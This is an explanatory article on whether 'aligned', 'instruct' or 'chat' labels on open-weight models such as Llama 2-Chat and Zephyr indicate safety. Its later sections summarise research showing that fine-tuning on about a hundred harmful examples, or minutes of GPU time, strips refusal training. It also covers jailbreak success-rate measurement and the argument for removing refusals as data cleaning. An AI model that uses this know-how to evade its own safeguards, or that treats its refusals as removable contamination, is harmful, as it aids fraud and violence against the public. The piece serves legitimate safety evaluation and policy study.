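# What an "aligned" or "instruct" label says about the safety of an open AI model

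## What "aligned", "instruct" and "chat" mean in a model's name

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight language model, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers publish these models on hubs such as Hugging Face, by far the largest, where each one appears as a checkpoint, a named copy of its saved weights. Typical names are Llama-2-7b-chat-hf and Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Chat" and "instruct" refer to a stage of training, and papers often describe the same models as "aligned".

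AI alignment is the research area concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend. People outside the field, such as a company choosing a model or an official drafting a rule about models, may therefore take the word "aligned" as evidence that a model will refuse to help with fraud or violence and will keep refusing. The strength of that evidence depends on what the developer did in training and on what other people do to the weights afterwards.

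### From pre-training to a published checkpoint

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is several generations old, but Meta documented each stage of its training, and a good deal of later safety research tested it. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) first describes pre-training, in which Meta trained the model on 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of publicly available text to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions, since a document could plausibly go on either way. Meta published this version under the plain name Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

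Everything after that is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. It starts with instruction tuning, which is further training on prompts paired with good answers. Meta began with public instruction datasets but found many of them too poor and too uniform, so it ended up relying on 27,540 examples from its own annotators. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) surveys the technique and describes its goal as training models to understand and respond to various instructions, ideally including ones for tasks that weren't in the training data. Its worked examples are tasks such as sentiment analysis, translation and picking out the names in a sentence. That goal doesn't include refusing harmful requests, so a model that had learned only to follow instructions would write a phishing email as readily as any other email.

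Preference training comes next. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from the model and marked the better one. From more than a million such comparisons Meta trained reward models, separate networks that assign a score $r(x, y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. If $y_c$ is the answer that the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one that lost, the basic form of this training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

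where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the other. Meta then trained the chat model toward high-scoring answers, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), through five successive versions. Safety enters the formula only through the annotators' choices. Had Meta told them to judge helpfulness alone, helpfulness is all that the reward would have captured.

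The checkpoint at the end of this process is named Llama 2-Chat. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) sorts 23 open-weight models by training stage, and their names follow more than one convention. Meta's Llama 3.1 has a bare name before post-training and gains "Instruct" after it. For most sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba labels the text predictor "Base" and gives the assistant the bare name, as with 8B-Base and 8B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has no stage label, although it has also been post-trained. A bare name can therefore belong to either kind of model. The same paper defines "instruct" as instruction tuning plus RLHF, with no mention of safety, and has a separate "safeguard" category for models that developers fine-tuned exclusively for safety work.

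"Aligned" is an even looser term. Touvron and colleagues write that RLHF serves to align a model with human preferences and instruction following, which describes the aim of the training. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) call a model aligned if it has had post-training designed to make its outputs helpful, honest and harmless, and they add that the resulting models follow instructions while refusing requests that violate their developers' policies. This definition combines a procedure, an intention and a result. A model can go through the procedure without the result. Zephyr's developers, for example, called their chat model aligned although they had given it no safety training.

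### Safety training as a separate ingredient

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Llama 2-Chat had extensive safety training, which Touvron and colleagues describe as three additions to the ordinary pipeline.

The safety training began with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour, in areas such as crime, hate and unqualified medical or legal advice, and then wrote a safe answer to each. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched to safety RLHF. It used a separate reward model for safety because helpfulness and safety can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but are unsafe, and a single score would blur that difference. The last step was context distillation. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile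 prompts, collected the safer answers, and trained the model to give them without the sentence. It kept a distilled answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original, because the method otherwise tended to produce vague and overcautious replies.

The paper illustrates the effect with a request to write a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early version of the model, which already had instruction tuning, wrote a usable plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery. The final version refused. This is weak evidence of what safety RLHF does, because the two versions also differ in many other ways. A better experiment in the same paper varied only the amount of safety data. Meta trained six variants on the same set of about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples. As the safety share rose,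 safety scores improved markedly and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed level. Meta's own reward models did the scoring, so the sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain. But Meta could have released any of the six variants under the name "chat", including the one with no safety data.

More safety data also led to more false refusals, which gives a developer some reason to use less of it. False refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 borderline requests that only looked dangerous, such as one for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

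A comparison across developers supports the same conclusion. Meta ran ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic text about social groups, on its own models and two competing families: Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and MPT, from MosaicML. The figures are the share of outputs that were toxic for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Family | Pre-trained checkpoint | "Instruct" or "chat" checkpoint |
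|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 14.53% | 7.89% |
| MPT | 22.32% | 16.33% |
| Llama 2 | 21.25% | 0.00% |

All three models in the right-hand column have the same kind of label, but their share of toxic outputs ranges from zero to one in six. Producing toxic text is a different failure from complying with a harmful request, and Meta was not a neutral tester.

### Three claims that a label might support

Someone who reads "aligned" as "safe" could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the model is safe as shipped, meaning it usually refuses harmful requests when somebody downloads it and simply asks. A stronger claim is that it is safe under hostile prompting, so it still refuses when a user tries a "jailbreak", such as disguising the request, putting it in a story or trying many phrasings. The third is that it is safe after modification, so it still refuses once somebody has changed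 its weights. Robust safety means safety both under hostile prompting and after modification, and a model can be safe as shipped without being safe in either of those conditions.

Careful training made Llama 2-Chat more resistant to hostile prompting but did not make it immune. Meta had more than 350 people attack its models over several months and fed the results back into training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer fell from 1.8 per attacker per hour to 0.45, or about one every two hours. Saglam and Kalogerias regard this weakness as fundamental, because a model learns its refusals from a finite set of examples while the possible inputs are effectively unlimited.

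Open-weight models differ most from a service such as ChatGPT in their safety after modification, because ChatGPT's weights stay on the company's servers. Anyone who downloads an open checkpoint can fine-tune it (train it further, usually on a small dataset) and publish the result as a derivative under a new name. Llama 2-Chat acquired its refusals through fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning could plausibly remove them. How easily this happens has to be tested by experiment. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so test results for the original checkpoint may not hold for the derivative.

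Meta also considered more safety testing necessary after post-training. It held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had enough time to test it with attacks, and it told developers to run safety tests tailored to their application before deploying any of the other versions.

### Measuring harmful compliance

Nearly all tests of these claims share a design. The researchers take a fixed set of $n$ harmful requests $P_i$, put each to the model $L$, and have a judge $J$ mark the answer 1 if it complied and 0 if it did not. The harmful-compliance rate, which papers variously call harmfulness rate or attack success rate, is the average of the marks:

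$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(P_i); P_i\big)$$

The symbols can stand for very different measurements. Meta's main test of Llama 2-Chat used roughly 2,000 hostile prompts. Three human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if a majority gave it a 1 or a 2. Saglam and Kalogerias instead generate 128 tokens of an answer, send them to an automatic classifier from OpenAI and take the highest of 13 category scores. There is no reason to expect the two methods to give the same model the same number. Touvron and colleagues at Meta also warn that their content standards probably favour their own models.

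Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates can be fairly compared if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions, and several of the paper's examples involve Llama 2-Chat.

One earlier study reported that its own attack succeeded 89% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 31% for a rival attack. But the rival got one answer per request, while the study's own attack got 392, under 49 different sampling settings, and only the most harmful-looking answer counted. With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without a jailbreak on the 7-billion-parameter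 version. Another study had reported that 31% of 160 plain requests succeeded on one attempt each. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the output more random, 83% succeeded. The judges in the two studies were not identical, but the researchers expected them to mostly agree.

The prompts themselves can be flawed, making a model look less safe for answering them sensibly. One of those 160 supposedly harmful prompts was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten prompts on political activities clearly violated the OpenAI policy it was meant to test.

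Then there is the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of compliance, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The rate that the researchers should expect to observe is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models each comply with exactly half of the requests. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's compliant answers and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, the observed compliance rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's compliant answers and wrongly flags 16% of the rest, the observed rate is 46%. The second model appears clearly safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

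A harmful-compliance rate means little outside the test that produced it. Comparing a model before and after a change, with the same requests and the same judge, is much sounder, although a change in the style of the answers could still alter the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their framework to prompting and note that attacks using access to the weights need a different setup.

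MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, designed one to compare models under ordinary and hostile use. It measures a "resilience gap", which is the share of acceptable answers under normal conditions minus the share under publicly known jailbreaks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* specifies that the same evaluator must judge both sets of answers. None of the 39 text models tested scored as well under attack as without it. This is good evidence that safety as shipped and safety under hostile prompting are separate properties in practice. The results are less useful for choosing a model, because MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists them without identifying the systems. The benchmark also doesn't cover models whose weights have been modified.

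### What names encode, and how people read them

Reading a model's name takes much less work than this kind of testing. Two studies examined what model names on Hugging Face contain, and neither has a category for safety.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, derived a scheme of twelve naming elements from a sample of models and applied it to the names of 14,296 models with more than 50 downloads each. The elements include architecture, size, language, task and dataset. "Instruct" falls under "reuse method", along with "fine-tune" and "distill". Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined by hand 384 names from a population of 52,227 language models. They put "instruct" under "training mechanism", a broad category that also includes the programming language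 Python. In both schemes, "instruct" describes how a model was made, which matches the history of Llama 2-Chat.

The label is only an informal record of method. Ajibode and colleagues counted 148 different naming conventions in their sample, and Hugging Face enforces none of them. They also found that 40.87% of changes to weight files were not reflected in the version name or the documentation. They detected these changes from the files' digital fingerprints, so some may not have affected behaviour. But an unchanged name doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint still has the weights someone tested months earlier.

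Engineers often treat a model's name as a primary indicator of what the model is and does, according to earlier research cited by Jiang and colleagues, particularly when the metadata and the model card (the description page published with a checkpoint) are insufficient. In Jiang and colleagues' own survey of 108 Hugging Face users, 64% said a name should include architecture, 57% size and 53% task. Safety was not an option because the researchers took the options from existing names, so the survey doesn't show whether users would want names to include it.

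The same survey asked how people notice a wrong name. Of the 52 who answered, 36 read the model card or other metadata, 24 inspected the model itself and 11 turned to outside sources such as papers and forums. Inspection meant looking at the architecture, checking memory use or running a few examples. This will reveal a model of the wrong size or type, but not missing safety training unless the examples include harmful requests. An automatic checker that Jiang and colleagues built can't detect missing safety training either, because it uses only the architecture, which is the same for Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat.

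There appears to be no survey of what users, deployers or policymakers infer from the word "aligned". The closest is in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), which surveyed 30 practitioners in January 2026 about trade-offs in aligning models that write code. The outcomes it listed were qualities of the code, such as security, compliance and readability. Participants read a tutorial on alignment techniques before answering, so their answers don't show what they had assumed beforehand.

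The claim that people misread the label is therefore an inference rather than a measured result. It rests on definitions like that of Saglam and Kalogerias, which include refusal in the word's meaning, and on evidence that engineers rely on names. One reason to doubt it is that about 70% of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had created models themselves, and people with that experience probably read "instruct" as the name of a method. Buyers and officials seem more likely to make the mistake, but neither survey set out to reach them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, strongly recommends that developers consult safety benchmarks when they select a model. This advice implies that the label is not enough, but doesn't show that anyone thought it was.

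## Zephyr: a model called aligned without safety training

In 2023, Hugging Face's H4 team released Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an aligned version of Mistral 7B, a pre-trained model from Mistral AI. The model card carries a warning that Zephyr has not been aligned to human preferences for safety. Both statements are true because they use "aligned" in different senses.

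### How the H4 team built it

The Zephyr team wanted a small model that was "aligned to user intent", meaning that it behaves in line with its users' preferences. They complained that earlier small models responded poorly to natural prompts and often gave incorrect answers, so alignment in this sense is mostly a matter of answer quality.

Meta paid people to write and compare answers for Llama 2-Chat. The H4 team used no human annotation and instead trained Zephyr on the output of larger models, a method called distillation. They began with UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on all of it produced a chatbot that capitalised words incorrectly and often opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals, filtered the dialogues for helpfulness and kept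 about 200,000.

For preference training, the team used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from language models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. They took the top-rated answer as the chosen one, $y_c$, and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one, $y_r$.

They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that does without the separate reward model that Meta had to train. It minimises

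$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability in a frozen copy from before this step. The formula has the same form as Meta's reward loss, but replaces the reward score with the logarithm of the ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_0$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, which was 0.1 for Zephyr. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. As with Meta's reward model, any refusals have to come from the chosen answers, which for Zephyr were determined by how GPT-4 rated them.

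A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. A small group could afford that, which helps explain why others adopted the recipe.

### What the helpfulness scores measured

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, ten times Zephyr's size, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model. Zephyr won 90.60% of these comparisons and the same Llama 2-Chat model won 92.66%, a difference within the margin of error.

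Preference training accounts for part of Zephyr's benchmark scores. In a side experiment, Tunstall and colleagues got 6.64 on MT-Bench from supervised fine-tuning alone and 7.00 after one pass of DPO. The AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 85.65% to 86.07%, which could be noise. They also warn that GPT-4 as a judge is biased towards models distilled from it and towards long answers that may be wrong. Since GPT-4 had also rated Zephyr's preference data, the scores are probably somewhat too high.

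The judge's bias is a minor issue for safety. MT-Bench covers writing, roleplay, reasoning, maths, coding, extraction, science and the humanities, and AlpacaEval mostly tests helpfulness, so a model could get the top score on both without ever refusing anything. The team acknowledged in their introduction that they didn't consider whether the models produce harmful outputs or give illegal advice. They explained that safety data is harder to curate when all of it has to come from other models' outputs.

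In an example from the appendix, Zephyr was asked for a scam text message. It wrote one about winning an iPhone, with a request for bank details, and added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes. The team thought including hostile prompts in the DPO step would probably have made the model safer.

### Two meanings in one model card

Hugging Face's model card for *zephyr-7b-beta* uses "alignment" in more than one sense without saying so. The "Alignment" column in its benchmark table lists training methods: RLHF for Llama 2-Chat, distilled DPO for Zephyr, and plain supervised fine-tuning for some others. Further down, the team writes that they "further aligned" the model with DPO on UltraFeedback. In both of these places, alignment means training a model to give better answers.

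According to Zephyr's model card, the H4 team removed the "in-built alignment" of the datasets before aligning the model, and found that this raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful. The card warns that, as a result, the model is likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so. Here "in-built alignment" must mean something like refusals and cautious disclaimers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had extensive safety training, so dialogues generated with it will contain some of its refusals, and a model trained on those dialogues learns to imitate them.

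The two meanings conflict when a request is harmful. A model that writes a scam message on request is aligned with the user's intent, but under the other meaning, writing it is the failure that alignment should prevent.

It is hard to tell how much safety behaviour the filtering removed. The paper's example, a chatbot remarking that it has no personal experiences, is a verbal habit rather than a refusal. The model card also gives no figure for the gain in helpfulness. Its table lists MT-Bench scores of 6.88 for the previous version, Zephyr-7B-alpha, and 7.34 for beta, but the two versions may differ in more than their filtering.

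### Alignment as refusals in the data

Other developers of open models also used the word in the second sense, and some were much blunter. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) argue that a training set is contaminated by "aligned answers", in which the model is reluctant to give the information the user asked for. Most of the researchers worked at GOAT AI, whose chatbot app had more than 3 million users. They built a training set from conversations in the app and the public dataset Guanaco. After cleaning out errors and duplicates, they removed the aligned answers, about a third of the data.

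To isolate the effect, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 twice with the same settings, once with these answers in the data and once without them. The model trained on the aligned answers did 4 to 33% worse.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 before fine-tuning | Aligned answers kept | Aligned answers removed | Relative gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 | 8.1% |
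| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 | 4.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 | 33.3% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 | 24.3% |

These percentages are relative, so the largest one makes the difference look bigger than it is. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the 33% is the difference between solving 15 of them and solving 20. Llama 2 solved 23 before this fine-tuning, so both fine-tuned versions did worse than the model they started from. The same was true on DROP, so the aligned answers can't have been the only problem with the data.

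Bekbayev and colleagues also did not train a control model on data with a random third removed, and they report one run per condition. Their description of the removed answers suggests another explanation for the gain. Many were uninformative, and some responded to prompts that weren't inappropriate. Removing false refusals could well improve a model without making it less safe. It is unknown whether that happened here, because all four benchmarks measure ability and the researchers ran no safety test.

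The experiment is modest evidence that training on many refusals can hurt a small model, but it doesn't show the effect of more careful safety training. Meta added safety data to Llama 2-Chat in measured amounts and found that average helpfulness stayed level. The paper does document well how the word "aligned" is used. A developer who used the word the same way would take "aligned" as a warning about quality and regard removing alignment as ordinary data cleaning.

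### How Zephyr did on safety tests

Researchers outside Hugging Face soon tested Zephyr and a range of other models on 200 harmful requests, worded plainly and without a jailbreak (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024, *HarmBench*). A classifier counted any clear attempt to comply, even if the result was flawed. Zephyr was unsafe as released, complying with 83.0% of the requests, while the three sizes of Llama 2-Chat complied with 0.0%, 0.5% and 0.0%.

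Skipping safety training doesn't always have such a large effect. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Mistral AI took no specific safety measures when training its own instruct version of Mistral 7B, yet that model complied with only 46.0% of the same requests. It may have learned to refuse from its training data, though the test can't confirm this.

The same researchers also trained a safer model from Mistral 7B, using UltraChat and building on Zephyr's code, but they added training against automated attacks. This model complied with 1.0% of the plain requests, so the base model and the dialogue data did not prevent refusals. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers didn't use Zephyr's preference training, and their model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, well below Zephyr. On a separate set of requests that came with supporting text, the new model still complied with 48%, compared with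 86% for Zephyr.

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller test, *SimpleSafetyTests*, with 100 prompts about suicide and self-harm, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse, and had three trained annotators label every answer. Zephyr-7B-beta answered 36% of the prompts unsafely, a lower rate than in the larger test, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat answered none unsafely. The tests differ too much to compare their rates, but Zephyr did far worse than Llama 2-Chat in both.

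Vidgen and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B-alpha, and only 9% of its answers were unsafe. From alpha to beta, the MT-Bench score rose by about half a point and the share of unsafe answers quadrupled. One would expect this pattern if the team had made the model more helpful by making it refuse less, but that can't be confirmed without a run that changed only the filtering. Someone deploying beta could easily recover part of the lost safety by placing an instruction to be careful and avoid harmful content before each conversation, which cut its unsafe answers from 36% to 17%.

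### Recent recipes with an "alignment" stage

Zephyr is obsolete as a chatbot, but Hugging Face still describes training in the same terms. In July 2025 it released SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, with its full training recipe. *SmolLM3* (2025) promotes the model as fully open and built with public datasets and training frameworks, so other developers can copy each stage. In a draft of the model card, Hugging Face describes the last stage of post-training as "alignment via Anchored Preference Optimization", a method related to DPO.

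The draft card also has a row of results labelled "Alignment", which come from MixEval Hard, a benchmark of difficult general questions. SmolLM3 scored 26.9 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B scored 27.6. SmolLM3 therefore did slightly worse on general questions, but the label could lead someone skimming the table to conclude that it is slightly less aligned. The limitations section lists factual errors, faulty logic and bias but doesn't mention harmful requests, and the card reports no safety test. SmolLM3 may still refuse such requests, since its training data could contain refusals, but the card gives no evidence that it does. Zephyr's card was more informative on this point because it at least had the warning.

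Other developers have adopted the stage name along with the recipe. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* applies the SmolLM3 blueprint to a small Llama model and refers to its "mid-training, SFT, and alignment stages" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). The documentation of Ludwig, an open-source training tool, calls its preference methods "alignment trainers" and the resulting model "the aligned model". Ludwig's *LLM Alignment with Preference Learning* defines such training as making outputs match human values and preferences. However, the tool accepts any pairs of answers a user supplies, so the resulting model is called "aligned" even if every preferred answer in the data is harmful.

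Some checkpoints have "aligned" in their names. The user timdef published *smollm3-dpo-aligned*, a derivative of SmolLM3 trained with DPO on a dataset from Anthropic. That dataset has comparisons for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so "aligned" may have a safety component here that it lacked for Zephyr, but readers can't tell that from the name alone.

### The case for the H4 team's usage

The team can fairly reply that they hid nothing. The paper's introduction includes the caveat about safety, and the model card repeats it in the first paragraph and again under "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". The model's name doesn't include the word "aligned", and the card that uses the word also gives the warning.

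They can also point out that they used the term as their field does. *AutoAlign* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes automated alignment as fitting language models to "human intentions and values". Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook*, which contains the Zephyr recipe, describes aligning models with "human and AI preferences". Neither phrase mentions refusals, and a model that starts doing what its users ask has moved closer to their intentions in the ordinary sense.

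This seems to me a good defence against a charge of deception.

It is weaker as a reason to rely on the word "aligned". "Values" is broad enough to include not helping with fraud, and the definition that Saglam and Kalogerias use requires training aimed at harmlessness, which Zephyr never had. Zephyr can therefore count as aligned under one definition and not under another from the same research field.

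A disclosure on a model card also informs only the people who read it, and the card can change. An earlier version, Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, stated that the model "should only be used for educational and research purposes". The later version keeps the warning about problematic text but drops that restriction. Both versions list the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

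## Llama 2-Chat: safety training removed with about a hundred examples

Llama 2-Chat is a better test of the "aligned" label than Zephyr, whose developers never trained it to refuse harmful requests. Meta gave Llama 2-Chat extensive safety training, and the released model refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. In October 2023, about three months after the release, four papers reported that a small amount of further training could undo most of the safety training.

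All four teams used harmful fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Each team tested the model on the same requests before and after fine-tuning, but the tests differ between papers.

### How few examples it took

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used the least data. They wrote 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful grade. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat started at 0.3%, or one request in 330. Fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples raised the rate to 50.0%, 50 examples raised it to 80.3%, and 100 examples raised it to 80.0%.

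Most of the damage came from the first ten examples, and going from 50 to 100 made no measurable difference. The model had become more compliant in general. It can't simply have memorised the answers, because the training examples did not overlap with the test requests. The measure is strict, since it counts an answer that GPT-4 graded 4 as harmless.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, tried the same thing on eight models from five organisations. Besides Llama 2-Chat and Falcon, they included Baichuan 2 from the Chinese company Baichuan, InternLM from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Vicuna from the Large Model Systems Organization. They trained each model on 100 examples, using at most one GPU hour (an hour on a single graphics processor). They then tested the models with 200 requests about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three topics the training examples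 did not cover. Any answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a violation. The ability scores in the table are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense.

| Model | Violations before | Violations after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
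| Falcon 7B Instruct | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| Baichuan 2 7B Chat | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B Chat | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| InternLM 7B Chat | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

As released, the eight models had violation rates ranging from zero to about one request in four. After training on 100 examples, their rates were practically identical. Meta's careful work had made Llama 2-Chat the safest of the group, but not noticeably harder to alter than Falcon. A good refusal score on the original checkpoint is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model will refuse after retraining.

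Fewer examples might have shown a difference between the models. Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples only for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, where 50 examples already produced a violation rate of 93.0% and 500 produced 100%. By their count, Meta had used about 100,000 examples for safety training, a thousand times as many as it took to undo that training.

In both studies, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat almost never complied with harmful requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it gave harmful answers to 80.0% of test requests in one study and 98.5% in the other. The studies used different training examples, test requests and standards for a harmful answer, so the gap isn't evidence that one group had a stronger method.

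The modified model also behaved unsafely in situations absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues trained only in English, but the modified 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat violated the rules on 98.5% of the test requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The unmodified model violated them on 19.5% of the requests in Chinese, 19.0% in French and none in English, so it was already less safe in Chinese and French. Every training example was a single question and answer, but the unsafe behaviour continued into a second turn in 28 of 30 conversations.

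### The largest Llama 2 for under $200

Neither group tested the 70-billion-parameter model, the most capable one Meta had released. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, which makes large models much cheaper to fine-tune. The whole budget was under $200, including renting one GPU and generating the training examples.

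The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the modified model refused 5 of them. On a second, public set of 520 requests, the modified model also refused 5, or about 1%.

Lermen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak. Under the jailbreak, the three sizes of Llama 2-Chat still refused 35 to 55% of the 520 requests, while the modified 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none. The safety training gave some protection against a hostile prompt but almost none against retraining, though stronger jailbreaks exist and might have reduced refusals further.

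But counting refusals can overstate how often a model complies. On the 520 requests, the researchers searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request", so a model that answered with nonsense would count as fully compliant. For the other set, they also had a person read all of the modified model's answers, and they reported the higher of the two refusal counts.

The same three researchers and Pranav Gade examined the quality of the answers more closely in a companion experiment on the 13-billion-parameter model, again for under $200. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that refusals on the 520 public requests fell from 99.03% to 2.11%, and to zero when the model got three attempts at each. Three contractors then judged answers to the 783 requests without knowing which model had written them. The modified model, also called BadLlama, followed about 99.5%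 of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. A reviewer rated its answers, on average, between moderately and very helpful.

Both teams withheld their weights and training data to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't rerun the two experiments exactly. But Qi's and Yang's groups got similar results, so the findings are unlikely to be a fluke.

Gade and colleagues compare their costs with Meta's. At $1.50 per GPU hour, pre-training the 13-billion-parameter model would have cost about $553,000, more than 2,700 times what they spent. That ratio shows how much a person saves by starting from Meta's weights instead of building a comparable model. The paper gives no price for Meta's annotators and testers, so the cost of removing safety training can't be compared with the cost of the training itself. The closest available comparison is the number of examples.

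### Why it matters that the models stayed capable

If fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests also ruined its knowledge and skills, such as programming, the damage would discourage misuse. Yang and colleagues point out that writing malware takes knowledge of software vulnerabilities, and that writing convincing fake news takes a good grasp of history and culture.

Removing the safety training left the models' general abilities mostly intact. In the table above, average ability fell by at most one point and rose by at most 2.6. Individual benchmarks moved more, with Baichuan 2 7B losing about six points on common sense. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the gains may come from lifting restrictions that safety training had imposed, citing the GOAT AI experiment on removing "aligned answers". With changes this small and uneven, chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

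The 70-billion-parameter model's scores barely changed either. Lermen and colleagues measured a rise from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, the set of exam questions, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of common-sense sentence completion. BadLlama did slightly worse than the original on most of eight benchmarks. Most of these tests have fixed right answers, so they are indirect evidence of how well a model would help with a crime. The human ratings of BadLlama's answers are more direct evidence.

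The chat model keeps its abilities after harmful fine-tuning, so people also have a reason to alter it rather than use the pre-trained Llama 2. The pre-trained model had no safety training to remove, but it only predicted text. Fine-tuning the chat model let the researchers remove the refusals and keep the assistant that Meta had built.

Someone choosing a model can't tell from ordinary benchmark scores whether its refusals have been removed. A derivative without them can score nearly the same on mathematics and reading as the checkpoint it came from.

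### Minutes of computing by 2024

Meta's next generation, Llama 3, was no more resistant. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, removed the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes on one GPU, for less than 50 cents, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. Volkov estimates that removal took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

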